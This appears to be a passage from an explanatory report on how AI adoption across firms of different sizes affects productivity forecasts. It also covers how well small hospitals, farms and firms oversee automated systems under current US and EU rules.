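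A small firm has little weight in this sum because it produces little. A supermarket chain with thin margins can have a lot, because the wages it pays are part of its contribution to the economy. A rural location doesn't change a firm's weight in itself, so a remote 4,000-hectare grain farm counts for more than a city café.

### Counting farms or counting output

American farms show how much an adoption rate can depend on whether farms are weighted by number or by value of production. The autosteering rates in the table below are for 2023 and come from Lim and colleagues. The other two columns show shares of the number of family farms and of their total value of production, recalculated from the same source.

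| Family farms | Share of farms | Share of output by value | Crop farms using autosteering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89% | 21% | 9% |
| Midsize | 6% | 22% | 52% |
| Large-scale | 5% | 57% | 70% |

The average adoption rate for autosteering on family farms is about 14 per cent if every farm counts equally, about 39 per cent if farms are weighted by land, and about 53 per cent if they are weighted by output. If autosteering cut costs by 2 per cent wherever farmers used it, the saving across all family farms would be about 1.1 per cent of costs, but a forecaster who counted every farm equally would predict 0.3 per cent.

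These averages are only illustrative, because the adoption rates cover crop farms while the shares of farms and output cover all family farms, including livestock farms. Small farms produced 46 per cent of the country's poultry and eggs by value in 2023, which gives them more weight here than they would have among crop farms alone. The calculation also counts a farm that uses autosteering on one tractor the same as one that uses it everywhere.

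The choice of weights also affects how large the benefit of helping small farms catch up appears. If small farms adopted autosteering at the midsize rate of 52 per cent, the average across farms would rise from 14 to 53 per cent, but the output-weighted average would rise only from 53 to 62 per cent. A programme that achieved this might greatly change daily work on hundreds of thousands of farms and still add little to national output.

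The same problem affects AI forecasts. The Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate of AI adoption is a better input than its rate for firms, but it may still be too low because large firms often produce more per worker than small ones.

### A low forecast

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reached one of the lowest well-known estimates. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, sets out the main inputs. AI could do tasks that account for about 19 per cent of pay, but only about a quarter of those tasks would be worth doing with it. On those, workers would save about 27 per cent of their time, an average from two experiments with writers and call-centre staff. Labour receives about 65 per cent of national income, so the rough sum is

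0.19 × 0.25 × 0.27 × 0.65 ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu's own calculation gives slightly less, around 0.07 percentage points a year. That figure is for total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. In terms of labour productivity, or output per unit of work, it is equivalent to about 0.1 points a year.

Acemoglu's forecast assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate about a quarter of the tasks AI could do. He took that share from Svanberg and colleagues' estimate for visual work when each firm builds its own system. Their upper estimate for systems shared across an industry, 88 per cent, would raise his forecast to nearly 0.4 points a year, even if AI did not improve. Most firms now rent AI rather than build it, so a quarter is probably too low for office work.

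### The OECD's scenarios

The OECD forecasts AI's productivity gains under different speeds of adoption. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) multiply an average saving of 30 per cent by the share of tasks AI can speed up and by the share of businesses using it in core functions, which excludes occasional uses such as drafting an email. Their scenarios assume that adoption follows an S-shaped curve as slow as electricity's, as fast as mobile phones', or in between, like that of computers and the internet.

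The OECD report quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) projects that AI will add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over a decade. Even the lower figure would be a large addition, since the report puts labour productivity growth in the G7 countries at only 0.6 per cent a year from 2014 to 2023.

Adoption seems to account for slightly more than half of the range from 0.4 to 1.3 points. In the American and British projections, about 30 per cent of businesses use AI by 2034 if adoption is slow, and about 60 per cent if it is fast. Doubling adoption would by itself raise the gain from 0.4 to about 0.8 points. The remaining increase to 1.3, a further factor of 1.6, comes from assuming that AI can help with more tasks. This split is approximate because the published figures are rounded and the full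 model includes effects that this simple calculation omits.

These forecasts probably understate AI's impact by counting businesses rather than output, because large firms adopt first, and overstate it by assuming that adopters use AI for all the work it could speed up. Suppose 30 per cent of businesses adopt AI and produce half of all output, but use it for only half of the suitable work. The effective adoption rate is then 25 per cent, close to the forecast's 30 per cent, so the two errors nearly cancel. If adopters used AI for only a tenth of that work, the effective rate would be 5 per cent and the forecast would be six times too high.

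### High forecasts from 2026

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* projected a higher gain, 1.8 points a year with existing models, based on people's conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic (2026) cut the estimate to about 1.0 after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails. A further adjustment for essential tasks that AI cannot speed up lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

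| Forecast for the United States | Added to yearly growth in labour productivity | Assumption about adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 0.1 points | AI is worth using for a quarter of the tasks it could do |
| OECD, slow adoption | 0.4 points | About 30% of businesses by 2034 |
| OECD, fast adoption and wider capabilities | 1.3 points | About 60% of businesses by 2034 |
| Anthropic, before adjustments | 1.8 points | Everyone who does the tasks uses AI for them |
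| Anthropic, after allowing for failures | About 1.0 points | The same |

Adhikari attributes the gap between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's forecasts entirely to their different estimates of how much time AI saves. In the experiments Acemoglu used, people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI. In Anthropic's data, they worked 9 to 12 times as fast. Both forecasts cover tasks worth 18 to 20 per cent of pay, so the amount of work covered does not explain the gap.

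Adoption explains about half of the gap between Anthropic's first estimate and Acemoglu's. Anthropic's was about 18 times as large. Only Acemoglu reduced the tasks to a quarter, which accounts for a factor of four, and Anthropic's larger time savings account for the remaining factor of four or five. After allowing for failures, Anthropic's estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's. Adoption still accounts for a factor of four, which leaves only 2.5 for capability, so adoption becomes the larger part of the disagreement. Adoption and capability are not fully separate, since a cheaper or more accurate model would be worth using for more tasks.

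Anthropic's estimates of the time Claude saves may be a poor guide to what late adopters would gain. People tend to use Claude for tasks they expect it to do well, and Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without help. If many non-users have little to gain from AI, as with hybrid maize in Kenya, applying early adopters' savings to everyone will overstate the total gain. On the other hand, the experiments Acemoglu used date from 2022 and 2023, and today's models are much better.

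Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and other groups to predict growth under different rates of AI progress. In the fastest scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the typical economist expected American output to be growing by 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, compared with 2.5 per cent in their overall forecast. Output in 2050 would be 25 per cent larger as a result. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, published under the same title, reports that economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance.

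The experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how quickly AI would improve. Those economic effects depend on adoption, but also on energy supplies, government policy and an ageing population, so the survey can't show how much of the disagreement is about adoption alone. When economists explained why advanced AI might bring only modest growth, they most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, as with electricity, cars and personal computers.

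### Starting late and using less

A forecaster can predict correctly when firms will adopt AI and still be wrong about how much they will use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) separates the timing of adoption from the extent of use for 25 technologies that spread between countries over the past two centuries. A country that starts late follows the usual diffusion curve some years behind, while one that uses a technology less follows a lower curve, even if it starts at the same time.

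"If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?" finds that the lag between rich and poor countries in starting to use new technologies has shrunk, while the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. In its model, late starts explain a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and lower intensity of use explains the divergence in the twentieth. Low income can also reduce use, so lower use may be partly a result of the income gap.

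A firm can lose more by using a technology lightly than by adopting it years late. Suppose full use saves 2 per cent of costs a year. A firm that starts five years late and then uses the technology fully loses savings worth 10 per cent of one year's costs. A firm that starts at once but uses it half as much loses 1 per cent a year, which adds up to 20 per cent of one year's costs over two decades.

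Comin and Mestieri studied countries, and firms within a country can copy one another more easily than countries can. But AI use among small firms already looks more like their second case, because a cheap subscription lets a firm start almost immediately, yet most adopters use AI narrowly. Productivity will therefore probably rise more slowly than the number of subscribers.

### Suppliers that others cannot replace

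A supplier with a small share of output has little weight in the sum, even when a whole industry depends on it. Suppose small rural hauliers collect all the milk from a dairy region and account for 5 per cent of the industry's costs. AI lets everyone else in the industry produce twice as much with the same resources, but the hauliers do not adopt it.

If the hauliers can buy more tankers and hire more drivers, the industry's cost per litre falls by 47.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if they had doubled their productivity too. Their slow adoption then makes little difference, which is consistent with the sum. If they can't find more drivers, the region can't sell any more milk. The dairies would still save resources, but the hauliers, who account for 5 per cent of the costs, would keep output from growing.

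How much a late adopter affects the economy depends on whether its customers can go elsewhere. The only vet or electrician within an hour's drive is harder to replace than a village gift shop, whose customers can buy online. Even when a business is hard to replace, the effect may be local, because a district that cannot get its machinery repaired will usually lose business to other districts before national output suffers.

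Tasks that AI cannot speed up also limit the gains within a job. If they take up half of a worker's day, doing the other half instantly only doubles the worker's output. Allowing for such tasks cut Anthropic's remaining forecast by between a third and two-fifths.

### When slow sectors take more of the spending

A sector's share of the economy can change as AI spreads, although the simplest forecasts hold it fixed. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that when productivity rises quickly in one sector, its products become cheaper relative to other products. If people don't buy much more of them, a growing share of spending goes to sectors where productivity has hardly changed.

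Suppose two sectors each start with half of all spending, and people always buy the two sectors' products in the same proportions. Productivity grows by 5 per cent a year in one sector and not at all in the other. The economy's productivity initially grows by 2.5 per cent a year. After 20 years, the slow sector accounts for 73 per cent of spending and the economy's productivity growth has fallen to about 1.4 per cent a year, even though productivity in the fast sector is still growing by 5 per cent.

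*Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) includes this effect in an earlier OECD forecast for the United States. Its main scenarios give a gain in labour productivity of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year. The gain is smaller when AI's benefits stay within a few sectors, such as finance and software, and demand for what those sectors sell does not grow much. The paper quotes earlier work describing growth as limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". The gain would be larger if AI also worked through robots, which could raise productivity in manual work.

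The expected gains from AI vary mainly by kind of work, not by size of firm. In the OECD's G7 forecasts, AI can speed up 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in sectors such as finance and professional services, but only about 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. A large building company may therefore gain little while a two-person accountancy practice gains a lot. Getting more builders to use chatbots would not increase the share of their tasks that AI can speed up.

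The effect reverses if people respond to cheaper software or legal advice by buying far more of it, because the fast sectors' share of spending then rises and growth speeds up. Nobody yet knows how strongly demand will respond to AI over a decade, so forecasters have to assume an answer.

### When adopters replace laggards

Late adopters matter less if other firms take over their customers. *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958), by the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane, describes how this happens in farming. The first farmers to use a better method cut their costs and earn more. As others follow, the harvest grows and the price falls. The remaining farmers must then adopt the method to limit their losses or give up farming. Cochrane called this a treadmill, because farmers must keep adopting new methods just to maintain their income.

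Suppose wheat sells for $6 a bushel and costs every farmer $5.50 to grow. A new machine cuts the cost to $4.80, so early adopters earn $1.20 a bushel instead of 50 cents. Once enough farmers have it, the price falls to $5.20. Adopters then earn 40 cents a bushel, less than before the machine existed, and farmers without the machine lose 30 cents. Buyers pay 80 cents less, so they receive most of the benefit.

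When farmers who are losing money sell their land to farmers who use a technology, the technology covers more of the harvest even if no one else adopts it. In the autosteering example, suppose large-scale farms took over half of the small farms' output and used autosteering on it at their usual rate. The output-weighted average would rise from 53 to about 60 per cent, close to the 62 per cent that would result if small farms adopted at the midsize rate. A forecast of national output would be nearly the same in both cases, even though many small farmers would have sold their farms in the first and adopted autosteering in the second.

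Many of today's small farms face less pressure to leave farming than Cochrane's account suggests. According to Lim and colleagues, 51 per cent of American farm households lost money on farming in 2023, and 85 per cent earned most of their income elsewhere. A family that lives on a teacher's salary can keep an unprofitable herd for decades. Its land is then unavailable to more productive neighbours, although the effect on output is small.

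Cochrane's account also fits trades that sell over long distances better than those that sell locally. Wheat from different farms is nearly identical and easy to ship, so an efficient farm in Kansas can take sales from an inefficient one in Ohio. A bookkeeper who uses AI can likewise win clients across the country. A hairdresser can't take many customers from another 50 miles away, so slow adopters in local services are more likely to survive.

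Growth could also come from very few adopters if AI speeds up research. Karger and colleagues review theories in which AI automates both production and the discovery of new ideas, and each reinforces the other. A handful of laboratories could then raise growth across the economy by inventing cheaper medicines or better batteries, even if small firms never used AI. The forecasting calculation leaves this out because it includes only savings on work people already do.

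### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI itself. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Forecasters with strong records on other questions expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Todd himself expected AI to solve 32 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94 per cent by September.

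Forecasts for a single year were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, which was almost exactly right. Forecasters were fairly close on two other tests but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Forecasters may therefore judge the next few months of progress reasonably well but still underestimate how much it accumulates over longer periods.

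The forecasters in Todd's comparison also underestimated use at work, but by less. Most expected workers to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. This share roughly corresponds to w in the forecasting sum, so it allows a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI would be worth using for just under 5 per cent of work, measured by pay, within ten years. Workers had apparently passed that level within about three years of ChatGPT's release, although some may have used AI for only a small part of each task.

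If those workers saved 27 per cent of their time, as in Acemoglu's experiments, the total gain would be about 1 per cent, or roughly a third of a percentage point a year. This total would already exceed Acemoglu's forecast for the whole decade. The estimate depends on workers turning the time they save into extra output, and nobody has measured how often they do.

Todd reports that AI has not had a large effect on national output or employment, and neither Todd nor most other forecasters expected one by now. This fits the calculation above, because ordinary year-to-year changes in growth could easily hide a gain of a third of a point. The lack of a visible effect is therefore good evidence against a very large gain so far, but not against a modest one.

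Company surveys give another reason for caution. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before, even though AI models had improved greatly in the meantime. Some companies may still be paying for training and new routines, which can reduce productivity at first.

The total effect of AI may have grown even though the share of companies reporting an effect stayed at 37 per cent. If those companies went from saving 1 per cent of their costs to saving 3 per cent, the total would triple and the share would still be 37 per cent. Profit is also an unreliable measure of productivity when rivals adopt the same tool. In the wheat example, adopters end up earning less per bushel than before they bought the machine, even though each bushel costs them less to grow. If competition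 among AI users works the same way, customers may receive most of the gain as lower prices, and many companies that use AI well will correctly report that it has not raised their profits.

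## Where is oversight of automated systems thinnest?

Among the cases with good evidence, oversight of automated systems is thinnest at independent hospitals and on small American farms. Independent hospitals often lack the staff and money to test their AI, and federal safety inspectors are not allowed to enter most American farms with ten or fewer employees. A small organisation's mistakes barely affect national output, but they can do serious harm to the people it serves, so someone has to check whether its automated systems work and notice when they fail.

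### Failures that nobody notices

The expected number of undetected failures in a year is

U = N × f × m

where N is the number of systems in use, f is the average number of failures per system, and m is the chance that a failure goes unnoticed. Late adoption lowers N. Small budgets tend to raise m, and f may also be higher for users who differ from those in the training data. Tools that workers use without the firm's knowledge add to N, and the firm can't check them.

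Suppose large firms run 1,000 automated systems that each fail twice a year, and they miss a fifth of the failures. They would have 400 undetected failures a year. If small firms run 500 systems that each fail three times a year, and they miss half of the failures, they would have 750. If they run only 200 such systems, they would have 300. Slow adoption can therefore keep small firms' total below that of large firms despite weaker checking, but only if they run few enough systems. In both cases a customer of a small firm faces the greater risk, with 1.5 undetected failures per system each year compared with 0.4 at a large firm.

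### How hospitals check their AI

The best national data on how automated systems are checked comes from hospitals. Many hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of developing sepsis or returning after discharge. A hospital can test a model by comparing the model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes.

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals. MedTech Dive reports that about 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models, and that 61 per cent of those users had tested them locally for accuracy. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, reports that only 44 per cent had tested them for bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some groups of patients.

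Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test their models locally if they had higher margins, belonged to a hospital group or built their own models. Nong and colleagues suggested that other hospitals' reasons for not testing included cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody required it (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

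*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) added results from the following year's survey. By 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82 per cent had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 71 per cent had tested all or most of them, up from 63 per cent a year earlier. The last column below shows the share of hospitals using predictive AI multiplied by the share of those users that had not tested most of their models.

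| Hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive AI | Users that tested all or most models for accuracy | All hospitals using mostly untested AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 21% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 25% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 22% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 20% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| Member of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 21% |

Rural and urban hospitals are about equally likely to be running mostly untested predictive AI. Fewer rural hospitals use predictive AI, but those that do are much more likely than their urban counterparts to have left most of it untested.

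That balance was different in 2023, when the figure in the last column would have been 28 per cent for members of hospital groups and 17 per cent for independent hospitals. Over the next year, group members tested much more of their AI, while independent hospitals adopted more AI without testing more. The rise among independent hospitals could be due to chance, because only about 170 of those in the 2024 survey used predictive AI. But if adoption keeps growing faster than testing, late adopters will account for more of the untested systems.

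How much hospitals test their models seems to depend more on group membership than on size or location. Testing rates differ by 35 percentage points between group members and independent hospitals, 15 between urban and rural hospitals, and 9 between the largest and smallest. These comparisons overlap, since many rural hospitals are also small and independent. A large effect of membership is still plausible, because one team can test models for every hospital in a group.

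Belonging to a hospital group may also make a rural hospital's testing look better than it is. The survey asked whether a hospital had evaluated its models with data from "your hospital or health system". If most of a group's records come from one urban centre, as in the Tennessee network that Brown and colleagues studied, a rural hospital could truthfully answer yes even if the test showed little about how well the models work for its own patients.

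Reliance on outside developers has mixed effects on oversight. Only 23 per cent of independent hospitals using predictive AI had built any of it themselves, compared with 55 per cent of those in hospital groups. A hospital that can build a model has people who can test one. But among hospitals using the leading supplier of electronic records, 80 per cent had tested most of their models, compared with 52 per cent of those using other suppliers. The leading supplier may make testing easier, or its customers may have more money and staff.

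These figures are self-reported, and about half of hospitals did not respond. In 2024, 15 per cent of users did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and Chang and colleagues appear to count those models as untested. A "yes" could mean anything from a quick comparison to a careful study. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) also notes that the depth of evaluation varies.

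The figures also do not cover tests of generative AI, which is spreading quickly. In 2024, 31.5 per cent of hospitals used it within their records systems and another 24.7 per cent planned to start within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

The survey counts hospitals rather than models, patients or failures. Large hospitals treat far more people and probably run more models, so they may well have more undetected failures in total. There is stronger evidence that each patient faces a higher risk at small and independent hospitals, because those hospitals test their models less and the models often fit their patients less well.

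### Which duties apply to small users?

Governments can go easier on small organisations by exempting them from a duty, by keeping the duty but simplifying the paperwork, or by keeping the duty and not enforcing it. The position in early December 2026 was:

| Law | Who gets different treatment | Does the duty still apply to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's law on automated decisions, from 1 January 2027 | Nobody, on grounds of size | Yes, with little money for enforcement |
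| EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Small and mid-sized developers | Yes, with simpler paperwork |
| US workplace safety law | Most farms with ten or fewer employees | Yes, without federal inspections |
| California's and New York's laws on advanced AI | All but the largest developers | No |

Colorado's 2024 AI law exempted small deployers (organisations that use AI in their own work) from some duties. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a law that has no such exemption, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). An earlier bill would have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in revenue, but it did not become law.

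Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. A three-person letting agency that ranks applicants by an automated score must tell them so in advance. If the score contributes to a rejection, the agency must explain the score's role within 30 days and offer a human review where that is "commercially reasonable".

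These notices can lower m, the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, at little cost. An applicant who learns that a score was based on someone else's debts can spot a mistake the agency would have missed. Notices work less well for errors the affected person can't see, such as a risk score slightly too low for everyone.

The new law no longer requires deployers of any size to assess a system's impact or run a risk-management programme. It also exempts most decisions by health-care providers in Colorado, so it does little about untested hospital models. Only the state's attorney general can enforce its disclosure rules. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need another 0.4 of a full-time post. With so few staff, the office will probably have to rely on complaints and is unlikely to look at many small firms.

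The European Union has chosen to simplify paperwork for smaller companies. Its AI Act sets the strictest requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and extended a simplified form of quality management from the very smallest developers to all small and medium-sized ones. Some of the relief now covers companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), an article from the industry group ACT. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists simpler technical documents and tailored limits on fines among the measures.

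The original Act stated that companies using simplified quality management still had to meet its other requirements, as the Future of Life Institute's online copy shows. But this relief depends mainly on the developer's size, which can be a poor guide to how many people a fault would affect. For example, a developer with 20 staff might sell a hiring tool to 2,000 firms.

Most of the high-risk rules do not yet apply to companies of any size. The July amendments postponed the rules for uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027 and others until 2028 (AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). They also weakened a duty already in force for everyone who develops or deploys AI. These organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The regulation cites the burden on smaller firms as one reason.

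### Farms without inspectors

On small American farms, federal safety rules can apply without being enforced. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the federal agency that inspects workplaces. Since 1976, Congress has barred it from spending money on enforcement at farms with ten or fewer employees, unless they have recently housed temporary workers in a labour camp (North Carolina Department of Labor's *Policy Clarification on OSHA's Enforcement Authority at Small Farms*). OSHA (2007) confirmed in a letter that the rules still apply to these farms, and it still listed the restriction in 2026.

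Under OSHA's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2024), inspectors can't visit an exempt farm after a worker complains, when there is an imminent danger, or even after a death. The agency also can't offer these farms training or technical advice, or include them in surveys and studies. It can, however, investigate a death at an equally small business in a low-hazard industry. States that run their own safety programmes may inspect small farms if they use no federal money to do so.

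The limit for exemption is based on the number of employees, excluding close family members, regardless of the farm's land, sales or profits. A highly profitable 4,000-hectare grain farm with three hired workers is exempt, while a 20-hectare vegetable farm with 15 is not. Automation can also move a farm below the limit. If a farm with 14 workers replaces five of them with driverless machines, the other nine immediately start sharing the fields with those machines. A year later the farm becomes exempt, and OSHA can no longer investigate if one of the machines kills a worker.

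Rules for the machines themselves could fill part of this gap by requiring manufacturers to make machines safe before farms buy them. The European Union's rules are still unsettled. The AI Act will not apply directly to products covered by the EU's machinery law, but the European Commission may add requirements for high-risk AI under that law, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Those requirements would cover farm robots that count as machinery. Even a well-designed machine can become dangerous if a farmer sets the wrong field boundary or leaves a sensor dirty, and inspectors on the farm are better placed to find such problems.

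### What checks on suppliers can catch

Laws that apply only to large developers may still protect small users, who mostly rent what those developers build. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes two such laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and gives them 72 hours to report such incidents.

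A bookkeeper who rents a chatbot has no duties under either law but benefits if the developer finds and fixes a dangerous fault. But both laws mainly address catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and they are not designed to detect whether a tool misreads a shop's invoices or a clinic's notes.

Even a thorough check on a supplier will miss faults that arise from local data or settings. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same tool and have 100 failures a year between them. Sixty come from the shared software and 40 from the clinics' own records or settings, and the clinics notice 40 per cent of each kind. That leaves 60 undetected failures. If better testing by the supplier prevents 90 per cent of the software failures, undetected failures fall to about 28, of which 24 are local failures that further tests of the shared software can't catch.

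A supplier's own results can also be misleading. When outside researchers tested a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records systems, the model had a ranking score of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, this was far below the advertised performance. Local testing can reveal such a gap even if the supplier reported its results honestly.

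### Compliance is also a fixed cost

The best case for exempting small firms is that complying with a rule costs them nearly as much as it costs large ones. If c is the yearly cost of compliance, the break-even rule for a shared system becomes

s × n > F / k + g + c

Suppose a screening tool saves a letting agency $10 per application and costs $500 a year. The agency breaks even at 50 applications a year. If compliance adds another $1,500 a year for notices, records and staff training, it needs 200. An agency with 5,000 applications pays only 30 cents each for compliance, while an agency with 100 would lose money by using the tool.

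Whether deterring that agency is a loss or a gain depends on whether the tool would have made fairer decisions than a busy owner. An exemption also saves money where a check would prevent little harm. A test that costs $20,000 is better value at a hospital where a fault would affect 50,000 patients than at one where it would affect 500.

Employee count is a poor measure of how much harm a system can do, and automation makes it even less reliable, since two people with good software could screen thousands of tenants. A threshold based on the number and seriousness of decisions would fit the risk better, although small firms would need a simple way to count them. Cheap duties, such as telling people about an automated decision, could apply to everyone, while expensive ones could begin at a higher volume. Colorado kept the cheap duties for all deployers but removed the expensive ones even for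 large firms, which can best afford them.

### Sharing the cost of tests

Small organisations can also share a test. Suppose a model used in hospitals has a one-in-ten chance of a serious fault at any given hospital, and an undetected fault does an average of $20 of harm per patient. A test that reliably finds the fault is then worth $2 per patient, so a $20,000 test is worthwhile at a hospital with at least 10,000 patients.

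Suppose $16,000 of that cost pays for designing the test and writing the software, and $4,000 pays for running it on one hospital's records. If ten hospitals split the $16,000, each pays $5,600 in total, and the test is worthwhile for a hospital with 2,800 patients. Adding more hospitals would lower that minimum towards 2,000, but not below it, because each hospital still has to test the model on its own patients. The smallest hospitals might also have to pool their records to get a reliable result, which could hide a fault that affects only one of them.

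The high rate of testing within hospital groups suggests that sharing works, but those hospitals may differ from independent ones in other ways. Researchers could test this more fairly by offering a shared service to a random half of the independent hospitals that applied, then comparing how many faults each half had found and corrected after a year.

The EU plans a different kind of shared testing in regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. Each member country has until August 2027 to set up at least one. The sandboxes will mostly help small developers, but a village clinic needs someone to test a finished product on the clinic's own patients.

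### Making suppliers help

From January 2027, Colorado will require developers of covered systems to give deployers a description of each system's known limitations and instructions for monitoring it. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed in August, those instructions should include methods such as collecting and analysing combined data on the system. A company that builds another firm's AI into its own product would have to pass on the original documents. This could save small deployers a lot of work, because one set of instructions serves every customer.

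Monitoring instructions are less useful to a firm with no staff to follow them, so the supplier could do the monitoring itself. For example, it could compare the AI's predictions with patients' outcomes at a hospital each month and warn the hospital when they diverge. Most hospitals get predictive AI from the company that runs their electronic records, so that company may have both sets of data. But it would have a commercial reason to play down bad results, so an outside auditor should repeat some of the comparisons.

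### Reporting failures

Simple incident reports could reveal faults that no small user would recognise alone. If a tool makes a serious mistake in one of every 500 cases, a clinic with 200 cases a year would see one every two and a half years on average, and might reasonably take it for a fluke. Across 500 such clinics, there would be 200 mistakes a year. Even if the clinics noticed and reported only a tenth of them, the supplier would receive 20 similar reports a year.

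The form for reporting failures would have to be short, since small-business owners have little time and may fear blame. A button in the software that sends the details to both the supplier and a regulator would probably produce more reports than a separate website. Reports alone can't show how often a tool fails, because they omit failures nobody noticed. Suppliers would also have to disclose how many times customers used the tool, and regulators would need occasional audits to estimate how many failures went unreported.

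No national dataset counts AI failures by the size, profit margin or location of the organisation using the system. The hospital survey covers testing but not harm, and no comparable survey covers testing by small shops, letting agencies or farms. Nobody can therefore reliably estimate f or m for small users, or say whether they have more undetected failures in total than large ones. The gap will be hardest to fill on small American farms, because the federal agency responsible for workplace safety is not allowed to survey them.
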